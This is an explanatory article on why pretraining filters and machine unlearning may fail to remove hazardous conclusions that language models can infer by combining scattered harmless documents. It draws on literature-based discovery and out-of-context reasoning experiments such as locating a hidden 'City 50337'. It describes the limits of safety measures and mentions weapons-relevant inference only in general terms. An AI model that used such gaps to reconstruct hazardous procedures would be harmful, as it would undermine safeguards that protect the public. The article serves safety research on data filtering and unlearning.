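# Hazardous conclusions inferred from scattered documents that never state them

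## Training data, unlearning and forget sets

A large language model learns nearly everything it can do from a very large collection of documents, its training corpus. Some of those documents contain information a developer would rather the model not learn, such as instructions for making a weapon. The developer can delete these documents before training, or try to undo their effect if the model has already learned from them. This addresses what documents state, but by combining hints scattered across many documents, a model can also reach conclusions that none of them states. A search for dangerous documents won't necessarily find those hints. Whether deletion can prevent such conclusions depends on how a model learns from its corpus and on what it means to remove a document from a model.

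### Learning from a corpus

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The predictions depend on billions of numbers called parameters. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage, and it uses text of every kind. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the same parameters on a much smaller collection chosen for a purpose, often conversations that show the model how to answer a question rather than continue a passage.

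*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full training run for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, with some computer code and scientific papers. Another 100 billion tokens followed, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The next stages were fine-tuning, on sample answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the pretraining text for the smaller Olmo 3 model comes to 23.7 terabytes, and all training after the base model was finished used 45 billion tokens. Pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as that later training, so the model presumably learns most of what it knows about the world,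 including hazards, during pretraining.

Some models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the Olmo 3 family, the Think models do this and the Instruct models answer directly. When a conclusion takes several steps, a person or a monitoring program can read the steps in a chain of thought, but if the model answers directly, any combining of facts happens in its internal computations and leaves no text to read.

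A large language model's training corpus does not fit inside the model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them, and the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a recent model they mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, could store one bit for roughly every 500 tokens it saw. This extrapolates from much smaller models, but the figure would have to be hundreds of times too low for the corpus to fit. When trained on ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then lost some of the memorised detail as they learned general patterns that help with many documents. These patterns should cause the most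 trouble for deletion, because they are spread over many documents and not contained in any single one.

A model's parameters contain no entry for a particular document that could be looked up and erased, although *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that models do keep some passages nearly word for word. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a model as reconstructing its knowledge while it computes an answer, unlike a database, which retrieves a record.

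### Filtering and unlearning

Before training, a developer can search the corpus and delete from it. A program that does this is called a pretraining filter, and it may remove whole documents or only passages. Filtering is routine, and a filter for hazards needs only a different criterion. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues scored web text for quality, and one of their sampling schemes dropped the lowest-scoring 40% and included the top 5% seven times. They also removed test questions from the later training data so that the model could not learn the answers.

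Some evidence suggests that keeping a subject out of the corpus keeps it out of the model. Ye and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to OLMo 2, an earlier family from the same institute, whose training data anyone can inspect. The largest model got 80 to 83% right when the questions came from documents in the corpus, and about 44% right when they concerned events after the models' release. This gap somewhat overstates how well filtering works. The group had discarded every question about later events that any of the three models ever answered correctly, which lowers the second figure. More importantly, later events leave few traces in earlier documents, whereas a subject that a developer deletes from an existing corpus may leave many in the documents that remain.

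Often the problem comes to light only when the model already exists. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain documents. These documents form the forget set; the rest of the training data is the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definitions. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the retain set, that is, everything in D outside F. Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which documents arrive, so two runs on the same data yield two different models, and the definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models:

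- Exact unlearning: the procedure's output has the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on R.
- Approximate unlearning: the two distributions differ by at most a tolerance τ, under some stated measure of distance. The measure may compare parameters, or it may compare the models' answers to a set of prompts.

In both cases the standard of comparison is a model trained on R alone. Training that model is one way to achieve exact unlearning, but *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls this intractable for large language models. Training the larger version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at the rental price Ettinger and colleagues assume. Most of that time went on pretraining, which a developer would have to repeat for every new deletion or batch of deletions. Shortcuts with the same guarantee exist, but Bogen and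 colleagues point out that they require a special training procedure from the start, so they don't work for a model trained in the ordinary way.

Most work on language models therefore adjusts the existing parameters. A typical method trains the model to perform worse on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to degrade performance on the forget set. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, which tends to damage unrelated knowledge too. Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal activations towards random noise when the targeted subject comes up.

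The second aim can work against removing scattered hints. Developers can seldom use the full retain set, because it is too large or they lack access to it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which is some general text plus harmless documents on subjects close to the forget set, such as ordinary academic papers where the target is hazardous science. If those harmless documents contain the hints, the method acts to preserve them.

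A model may also stop answering questions about a topic without having forgotten it. Yoon and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call unlearning only stops a model from answering, and that a fall in correct answers does not show that it now resembles a model trained without the forget set. Their examples include work on WMDP, a set of test questions about biological, chemical and cyber risks. Ye and colleagues found a related gap in models that had not undergone unlearning. For rare facts, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored 54%.

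### A promise about documents

Even if resources were no constraint, exact unlearning would only produce a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set. A perfect pretraining filter that removed the forget set would achieve the same result more directly. Any conclusion that a model can infer from the remaining documents would therefore survive both procedures, even when they work as intended.

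Yoon and colleagues explicitly accept that if the same information occurs elsewhere in the retained data, the retrained model should be able to answer questions about it, and so should a correctly unlearned one. They have in mind mainly duplicates, paraphrases and independent sources, but this definition of correct unlearning does not distinguish information that one retained document repeats from information that several retained documents jointly imply.

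Exact unlearning can still remove abilities. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that became better at mathematics by training on solutions its developer had no right to use. If those solutions are the forget set, exact unlearning must also remove the improvement, even on problems the solutions never covered, to the extent that a model trained without them would lack it. Whether an ability remains depends on whether the rest of the corpus is enough to produce it, not on whether anyone wanted it removed.

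Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image-generation model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. This excluded unlicensed studio drawings of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the licensed pictures included personal photographs, such as those people take at Disney World. In this case, the training data still showed the character directly, if incidentally. Bogen and colleagues expect harder cases in safety. A high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, though no lesson in it is objectionable, and deleting all of high-school chemistry would remove far too much.

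Barez and colleagues rank the possible targets of unlearning by difficulty. Removing the effect of particular documents is relatively straightforward. General knowledge that many documents share is harder to remove, and abilities that arise when a model combines several kinds of knowledge are hardest, since nobody can say which documents produced them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which traced models' answers back to pretraining text, gives this some support. Answers to reasoning questions drew on a broader set of documents than answers to factual questions did and relied less on each one, so deleting any one document would change little.

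### Choosing what to forget

All of these definitions take the forget set as given. In practice, it is chosen document by document. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most unlearning requests name particular passages that contain sensitive information. When a request concerns a person or some other entity, developers usually collect passages about that entity and treat those as the passages to forget. Similarly, a filter for dangerous material scores each document by its contents and removes those above some threshold.

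It is already hard to decide what should be forgotten. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures covers family photographs, or photographs with the person in the background. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The procedure also assumes that one can tell whether a document belongs in the forget set by reading that document alone. A document's score does not depend on what else is in the corpus.

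A harmless example shows where this might go wrong. Suppose a developer wants a model never to learn about Lisbon and deletes every page that names the city, in any language. A freight company's online distance tables list its Lisbon warehouse only as Depot 17. Separate pages give the depot's straight-line distance to Madrid (about 500 kilometres), Paris (about 1,450) and London (a little under 1,600). Neither the filter nor a human reviewer would have a reason to remove any of these pages.

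A patient reader with the three pages and a map can draw a circle of 500 kilometres around Madrid and one of 1,450 around Paris. The circles cross at two points, one in the sea off south-eastern Spain and the other at Lisbon, and the distance from London confirms the second. The reader still does not have the name, because every page containing it is gone, but knows there is a city at that spot and can connect it with whatever the remaining pages contain about a large port at the mouth of the Tagus. With a real hazard, the name would probably be the least important part.

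Unlike this reader, a model is trained on the three tables at different times, among trillions of other tokens, and with no instruction to draw circles. It is far from obvious in advance whether the model can still learn the city, though researchers have since run an experiment along these lines. If it can, would the developer next have to delete one of the tables, all of them, or the map?

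## What documents can imply without stating

A patient reader can work out from the depot tables that the city is Lisbon, although none of them names it. Which tables a developer would have to delete depends on what counts as documents jointly implying something, and that depends on the reader.

### Joint implication

Take a reader, a group of documents and a conclusion. Before opening any of the documents, the reader already gives the conclusion some probability, the prior. The documents jointly imply the conclusion for that reader if

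- after reading all of them, the reader gives the conclusion a high probability, and
- after reading any one of them alone, the reader gives it little more than the prior.

In symbols, where c is the conclusion and d₁ to dₙ are the documents, P(c | d₁, …, dₙ) ≥ h, while P(c | dᵢ) ≤ P(c) + ε for every i. The values of h and ε are a matter of choice. A doctor might want h to be 0.95 before prescribing a drug. But someone who can easily test ten candidates needs only a list of ten that includes the right one, so h should probably be much lower for dangerous conclusions.

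Documents that individually provide no information about a conclusion can together establish it. Information theory has a standard example. Two fair coins are tossed, and X and Y record the results, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. T is X XOR Y ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. T is 1 in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so the odds are even. Learning that X is 0 rules out one outcome with T = 1 and one with T = 0, so the odds are still even. As *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) points out, X has excluded half the possibilities and still provides no information about T. The reader can determine T only after learning Y as well.

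Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) gives the values for this case: I(X; T) = 0, I(Y; T) = 0 and I(X, Y; T) = 1 bit. A filter that scored the two reports separately would correctly give each a zero. But the total also breaks down as I(X; T) + I(Y; T | X) = 0 + 1, so a reader who has already seen X gains the full bit from Y. Checking documents in pairs would not be enough either. If T records whether the number of heads in ten fair coin tosses is odd, knowing any nine results still leaves a 50% chance of either answer.

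Real documents seldom meet these conditions exactly, and the depot tables fail the second. A circle with a radius of 500 kilometres around Madrid passes close to Lisbon and Barcelona but to few other cities of that size, so a reader with only the Madrid table might give Lisbon one chance in three or four. In such cases it is more useful to ask which groups of documents are enough to reach the conclusion. A group is a sufficient set if a given reader can reach the conclusion from it but not from any smaller part of it.

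For a reader who knows the map of Europe and assumes that a freight company keeps its warehouses on land, the Madrid table and either the Paris or the London table are a sufficient set, because each pair of circles crosses only at Lisbon and in the Mediterranean. The Paris and London circles cross at Lisbon and in south-eastern Poland, so those two tables leave the reader undecided. Deleting only the Paris table or only the London table therefore achieves nothing, because the other still identifies Lisbon when combined with Madrid's. Deleting the Madrid table would do the most, although the reader might still lean towards Lisbon because it is much larger than any town near the crossing in Poland.

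The sets of documents that matter for safety are those that lead to a dangerous conclusion although each document is harmless alone. Such a conclusion is a hazard in combination. The definition requires each document to be harmless, not only to say little about the conclusion, because a page that says little about it may still be dangerous for another reason. An ordinary filter would remove that page, which might by luck make the conclusion impossible to infer from the rest.

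### Deduction, induction and assembly

Documents can imply a conclusion in at least three ways, which differ in how much depends on each document.

In deduction, a few documents each state a premise, and the conclusion follows by a rule. For example, if one page gives the weight limit of a bridge as 12 tonnes and another gives the weight of the town's fire engine as 14 tonnes, it follows that the fire engine cannot use the bridge. Each document is needed unless another states the same premise.

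In induction, many documents each make the conclusion slightly more likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a certain food additive causes headaches, and then reads diary entries that are each 1.5 times as likely if the additive causes headaches. One entry raises the probability to 0.15%. Each independent entry multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 25 entries raise the probability to about 96%. In a collection of a thousand such entries, any 25 are enough, so deleting a particular 25 does not prevent the inference.

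In assembly, the conclusion is a procedure whose steps come from different documents. Someone could build a harpsichord from a book on choosing timber, another on string tension and a third on cutting plectra, if they could work out the order of the steps and fill the gaps between the books. Because the result has to work, the relevant probability is the chance that the attempt succeeds. People have pieced together bomb designs from open sources in roughly this way.

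Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, used a different classification, which has five forms of unnoticed knowledge and no entry for procedures. The undrawn conclusion from two or more premises corresponds to deduction, and the combined evidence of weak, independent tests corresponds to induction. The other three forms are hidden correlations, solutions to analogous problems, and published evidence that refutes or qualifies a hypothesis without anyone having noticed.

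### What the reader brings

The probabilities in the definition of joint implication are those an actual reader reaches with the time and skill they have, so joint implication differs from logical consequence. The axioms of arithmetic entail every theorem anyone can prove from them, but a student who has learned the axioms does not yet know the theorems.

Readers who already know part of the answer need fewer documents. The fire chief knows the weight of the engine, so the chief needs only the page about the bridge instead of both documents. A reviewer without that knowledge would see nothing in the page worth removing. Readers also differ in what they can work out. Someone who doesn't think to draw circles won't reach the conclusion from the depot tables, even with all three and a map. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, described a decade of searching medical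 journals for unstated connections with software. They concluded that recognising a meaningful connection takes a high level of subject expertise, and they left that step to a human.

If a developer tests a filtered corpus by training a language model on it, the test shows only what that model can infer from the corpus. A stronger model, with more knowledge and better reasoning, may infer more from the same documents.

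The line between a reader's background knowledge and the documents is also partly a choice. The map of Europe is background knowledge for a person, but a model starts with none, so it must have learned the same geography from a map or some other document, which a developer could in principle delete.

### Borderline cases

If someone blacks out the last word of "The Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France, which is Paris," any reader can restore it. The page no longer states the word but still implies it without help from other documents, so it is a sufficient set with one member and not a case of joint implication. The same is true of a paraphrase, such as a page that refers to Lisbon only as "the great port at the mouth of the Tagus." A keyword filter would miss both pages. A filter based on what a page conveys could catch them, and deleting the page would be enough unless other pages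 convey the same thing.

Suppose a table gives a lake's water level for each of the last sixty years, and the figures show a slow decline that nobody has remarked on. For a reader who would plot the figures, the table implies the decline by itself. If the same figures were spread across sixty annual reports, one in each, no single report would show a trend, but the reports would jointly imply it, even though the information is the same. This difference matters because a developer deletes documents, or sometimes passages, and needs to know whether deleting one of them would be enough. The definition should therefore apply to whatever unit the developer deletes.

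### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, began investigating whether published texts contain conclusions that nobody has stated. He coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for such conclusions. His first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers.

*EpiphaNet* retraces Swanson's search. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. Swanson then searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on how similar changes in the blood might help Raynaud's patients.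 The two groups contained virtually no references to each other, and nobody had published the hypothesis that fish oil might help.

The argument has something of the XOR structure. Knowing that fish oil thins the blood is not enough to tell whether it helps or harms these patients; one must also know whether their blood is too thick or too thin. A survey, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025), accidentally demonstrates this. It states both links backwards, with thin blood in Raynaud's patients and thick blood from fish oil, but still arrives at the right hypothesis because the errors cancel.

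A clinical trial soon followed. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports on 32 patients who took capsules of fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with the primary form, which occurs without another underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients with the secondary form did not benefit. Swanson counted an early report of the trial as support for his method, which seems fair, although the trial was small and its main results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

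By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples, all from biomedicine. In the best known after fish oil, Swanson found eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium, and more than twelve research groups later reported either a deficiency in patients or some benefit from supplements. But the link had already been published. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1973 German article reporting that ten migraine patients' attacks stopped after magnesium injections. Other articles had cited it only twice in fifteen years. For doctors in 1987, a forgotten article was little more use than an unstated implication. The difference matters for a model trained on the whole literature, because a developer who found an article stating the link could remove it from the training data. The example also shows how hard it is to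 establish that no document states a conclusion.

The most serious criticism is that the same method produces so many other connections. Swanson counted over 300 million possible pairs of a substance and a disease in the index terms of a medical database. Small and Garfield (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, suggested that real links may run through several intermediate steps, which would multiply the candidates again. When *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) reran the search on article titles with both Raynaud's and fish oil specified, the two literatures shared only 27 terms, including "blood viscosity". The search is much harder when it starts from the disease alone. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything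 that shared connections with Raynaud's, whether the link was already known or only implied. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared connections and 1,512th by a measure based on mutual information.

Swanson could therefore infer the fish-oil hypothesis from the literature, but a program that counts connections would have given it little more weight than a thousand others. Most paths between concepts mean nothing, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes, and a path has value only if the evidence supports each link and the whole makes sense as a mechanism. When a conclusion is hazardous, the many meaningless paths offer some protection against readers who cannot tell them from good ones, but much less against readers who can. Swanson also applied his method to viruses as weapons, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

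### Predicting materials from old abstracts

Swanson's searches needed a person to recognise a plausible link. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) tried to find links without that step. They used Word2vec, a program that represents each word by a list of numbers, here 200 of them, and adjusts the numbers to predict which words appear nearby. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. The group collected about 3.3 million scientific abstracts from 1922 to 2018 and trained the program on the 1.5 million that dealt with inorganic materials, giving it no other chemical knowledge.

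They then looked for thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into electricity. Some compounds had numbers close to those for "thermoelectric" although no abstract mentioned them alongside that word or its relatives. One was a compound of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium. Abstracts tended to mention it near words such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are also common around known thermoelectrics. This is Swanson's kind of link, but with many weak intermediate terms instead of one or two strong ones, so it is closer to induction than to deduction.

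To test the predictions, the group built 18 collections of abstracts, each containing only those from before a cutoff year between 2001 and 2018. They trained the program afresh on each collection, listed its 50 best candidates, and counted how many later appeared in an abstract alongside a thermoelectric keyword. Within five years, a listed material was on average eight times as likely to do so as a random material from the collection that nobody had yet studied as a thermoelectric. The top five from abstracts before 2009 included copper gallium telluride, which researchers first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and which was among the best known by the time of the study. Two of the other four took eight or nine years to appear in the literature, and nobody had studied the remaining two.

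There are two reasons for caution. An abstract counts as a success even if it reports that the material performs badly, so the program may partly be predicting what chemists will try next. The program's advantage over randomly chosen materials also falls from eight times to three when those materials all have a band gap, a property most thermoelectrics need. Some of its skill therefore lies in picking materials that any chemist would have considered first. However, the ten highest-ranked candidates with computed data had an average power factor (a component of thermoelectric performance) of 40.8, against 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. Those figures come from physical calculations, so research fashions don't affect them.

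A manual search also showed that other researchers had already studied 48 of the first 150 predictions, in papers outside the collection. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to discover new materials, but it supports the method as a way to infer what documents don't state, because the program had not seen those papers.

Even so, the abstracts did not make any particular compound highly likely to be a good thermoelectric. They yielded a list of fifty compounds, each with a much better chance than one picked at random. Someone with a laboratory could test the compounds on such a list, so a high value of h can make a hazard look smaller than it is.

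### Language models and the same task

Language models can follow an argument through whole sentences, including negations, which Word2vec ignores. Recent systems use them to read papers and propose hypotheses. *HypER* (2025) trained a small model to tell valid from invalid chains of reasoning across scientific abstracts and to base its hypotheses on the evidence in them. *BioDisco* (2025) describes agents, mostly running on GPT-4.1, that propose biomedical hypotheses and revise them against the literature. The paper tested whether the system could predict discoveries made after a cutoff date, and had nine researchers judge its hypotheses.

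Such systems had achieved modest results by 2025, according to two assessments. In April, *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (2025) described the use of language models to generate hypotheses as still at an early stage. In December, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) reported gaps in capability when models had to propose hypotheses, test them by simulation or experiment, and revise them. Models have improved a great deal since, so these judgements may already be out of date.

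Better scores would not be conclusive, however, because the answer may have been in a model's training data. *RATIO* (2026), a test of how well programs retrieve relevant passages from computer-science papers, reserves its newest papers for testing. Scores were substantially higher in pilot experiments without that separation by date, as would be expected if the test passages had appeared in the models' pretraining data. *AssayBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its designers thought that pretraining had probably covered much of the published literature, so they added 19 experiments published after September 2025.

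Tshitoyan and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new model for every cutoff year, which few could afford to do with a large language model. Most newer systems, such as HypER and BioDisco, are given the relevant papers when they combine them, whereas the word vectors held only what training had left in their numbers. This difference matters for deletion because a language model that learned harmless documents in pretraining, and later answers a question without seeing them again, is in the same position as the word vectors. Fine-tuning experiments can test that case at much lower cost, because researchers can invent a latent fact, write documents that reflect it but never state it, and know that it was not in the model's earlier training data.

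## Facts inferred from many indirect training examples

In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a place identified only as City 50337. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it the documents again or letting it write out a calculation. The answer was Paris, and across several hidden cities the model gave the right name more often than not.

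The worry behind the experiments is that deleting hazardous information from training data might leave hints behind, such as descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. Whether the results support that worry depends on what exactly the models learned and how much the set-up helped them.

### Hidden values, documents and questions

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a primer by a member of the same group, uses the term for cases where a model reaches a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the context window, meaning the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. Sometimes the model combines two separately learned facts. In the inductive form, it infers a latent fact from many training examples that reflect it.

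Treutlein and colleagues define a task for the inductive form by a latent value z and two functions that produce text from it:

- φ_T produces the training documents: d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z).
- φ_E produces the test questions: Q ~ φ_E(z).

The sign ~ means the texts are random samples, so one value of z can produce many different collections. In the example, z is Paris, φ_T produces statements, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, and φ_E produces questions, such as which country City 50337 is in. The task tests inductive out-of-context reasoning if the questions differ in form from the documents, if a model can answer them well only by learning z, and if none of the documents appears in the prompt.

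This is looser than joint implication because it doesn't limit how much a single document may reveal. A document that named the city outright would satisfy it. But in the tasks the group built, most single documents reveal little.

The group used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 on five tasks and GPT-4 on four of them. They phrased the observations in many ways so that the model would not overfit to one template. They did not train on the kinds of question they later asked, except in one part of the functions task.

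### Locating a hidden city

For the location task, Treutlein and colleagues chose the centres of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos and gave each a random five-digit code. They compared each hidden place with 500 known cities in many countries, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not succeed by recognising a near neighbour. Each document gave either a distance or a compass direction. They added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance, converted about half of the distances to miles and rounded them all to the nearest hundred, which kept the model from matching them to figures it had memorised in pretraining. Five phrasings of each question, plus some comparisons among the hidden places, produced 5,045 documents per place. They trained the model on each document once.

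Ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5, each with its own set of codes, gave the correct name 56% of the time on average. When asked which of five dishes was common in the city, with the four wrong answers taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. No document had mentioned food or countries, so the models must have combined what they inferred about the city with what they already knew about the world.

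The set-up helped by giving the model reason to treat City 50337 as a code for a real city. Every document and question began with the same instruction, which described the model as working for a company that encodes cities and having access to their real names. A reader of the freight tables gets no such hint about Depot 17.

The group also deliberately chose famous cities as the hidden places. When the hidden place was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish London from Paris but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. A careful reader may also favour the larger city at first, but exact distances should soon correct that, and they did not correct GPT-3.5. If a developer has already deleted the documents that state a dangerous fact, the fact is probably less familiar to the model,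 as Ankara is compared with Paris, because the model never saw those documents.

### Coins, functions and parities

In the coin task, each document reports a single flip of one of four coins with meaningless names. Two coins are fair, one favours heads, and one favours tails equally strongly. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% for the other half.

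Even an ideal reader needs many flips to tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% coin by only 8/7, or about 1.14, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. The share of heads in n flips has a standard deviation of about 0.43/√n, and the halfway mark of 75% lies 0.05 from either bias. For the reader to guess correctly 90% of the time, 0.05 must be about 1.28 standard deviations, which makes √n about 11 and n about 121. Treutlein and colleagues computed the exact minimum, which is 122 flips for 90% accuracy and 200 for 95%.

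They then asked each model whether 100 flips of its coin had more likely produced 70 heads or 80. All the models gave 80 the higher probability, whichever coin they had trained on, so half of them were wrong. But the models trained on the 80% coin gave it a higher probability than the others did. From these probabilities alone, the group could identify the coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4. The models' probabilities reflected a difference that takes more than a hundred documents to detect, but their answers did not reveal it.

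The models also overstated the coin's bias, all predicting heads with a probability above 90% when it landed heads 80% of the time. The researchers did not know why, but suspected either the earlier training that turns a model into a chat assistant or undisclosed details of OpenAI's service. GPT-3.5 could usually identify which side a coin favored but could not tell a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 did both well.

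In the functions task, the hidden value is an arithmetic rule. The group gave random six-letter names to 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 or x divided by 3 and rounded down. A typical document contained a short Python program that applied one function to a whole number between −99 and 98, followed by the result. A single document gives little information about which function was used. If the input is 19 and the output is 6, the function might be x divided by 3 and rounded down, or x − 13.

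After training on 96,000 documents, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition of most of the simple functions at least some of the time, but it struggled with compound functions that multiply and then add. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but, unexpectedly, showed no sign of having learned x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The researchers could not explain the difference.

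An obvious worry about this task is that GPT-3.5 had already seen these simple functions in pretraining, along with examples of their inputs and outputs. Treutlein and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with functions that add or subtract large, arbitrary numbers, and the model still did well on functions such as x + 883. It could also find a possible input for a given output. This was not guaranteed, because language models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". The researchers suggest that the model already knew how to invert arithmetic and needed only to identify the function.

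Combining functions was harder for the model. Here the group did train on the test format, showing the model sums and successive applications of eight of the functions, and then tested it on the same tasks with the other eleven. The model beat the baseline by 20% when adding or subtracting functions and by 6% when applying one after another.

In all the tasks so far, the model can attach the hidden value to a name such as City 50337. The mixture task has no such name. In each run, the group picked two of five functions. Each document contained three inputs with their outputs, all from one of the two functions, and did not name the function or mention that there was more than one. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. But when the group listed all five functions and asked which ones could have been in use, the models did poorly, although better than the baseline.

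Parity learning, the last task, has the structure of the XOR example. Eight variables each have the value 0 or 1. Each document adds up four, five or six of them and gives 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. When no variable appears twice in a document, the result alone provides no information about any one variable, so a reader has to solve many documents together like a system of equations. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and could use the values in other small programs.

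In this test, the model could have learned the variables' values from the easiest documents without ever solving the harder ones. The group drew the variables at random and allowed repeats, and two copies of the same variable cancel out because their sum is always even. Of the possible five-variable draws, about 18% reduce to a single variable, which reveals its value. If the three document lengths are equally common, these make up about 6% of all the documents, or roughly 240 for each variable.

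### Guesses, prompts and model size

A model may give the right answer without having learned anything. For example, it might sometimes say that an unknown function is x + 14 because that is a plausible answer. For most tests, Treutlein and colleagues therefore asked the fine-tuned model about the other names and counted how often it gave the same answer. They used this baseline instead of the original model's score because the original often refuses to answer questions about a meaningless name. A model that had learned the list of 19 functions but not which name went with which function would score 1 in 19. For multiple-choice questions about cities, they used the original model's score, since a model may tend to pick the most famous option. The fine-tuned models beat the baselines on nearly all tests, though sometimes only slightly.

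The group also tested in-context learning by putting up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of the original GPT-3.5 and asking the same questions, again without a chain of thought. This did worse than fine-tuning on every task and essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. Fine-tuning used thousands more documents, but in-context performance hardly improved between 10 and 200 examples. However, the group had not tried to get the best results from in-context learning, and they had picked the tasks to demonstrate inference through fine-tuning.

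The fine-tuned model probably inferred the city gradually during training, rather than memorising the distances and working out the city only when asked. GPT-3.5 could not work out the city in one step even with 200 documents in its prompt, so it probably could not do so from memory either. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained only the numerical representations of new words on logical axioms, such as that a relation is symmetric, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Models mostly did better than chance on new tasks, though not consistently, and the analysis also suggested that the core of the reasoning happened during training.

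GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the group gave to both. On three of them it was no better at predicting the training documents themselves, so the gain came from drawing conclusions and not from learning the examples more accurately. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, but the two models may differ in other ways, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The group also tried parity learning on the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and both beat the baseline. The smaller one did better when asked directly for a variable's value, and the larger one was better at using the values inside programs.

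Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable because results varied widely between runs and with the wording of the prompt. They thought that models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake, since that would take much more complex reasoning. They made that judgement in 2024 about two models that OpenAI has since replaced. Newer models reason far better, but better reasoning in a written chain of thought does not guarantee better inference during training, and little evidence has been published on recent models. Evans's reading list of March 2026 has four entries under inductive out-of-context reasoning, and only one of the three later entries revisits the original tasks.

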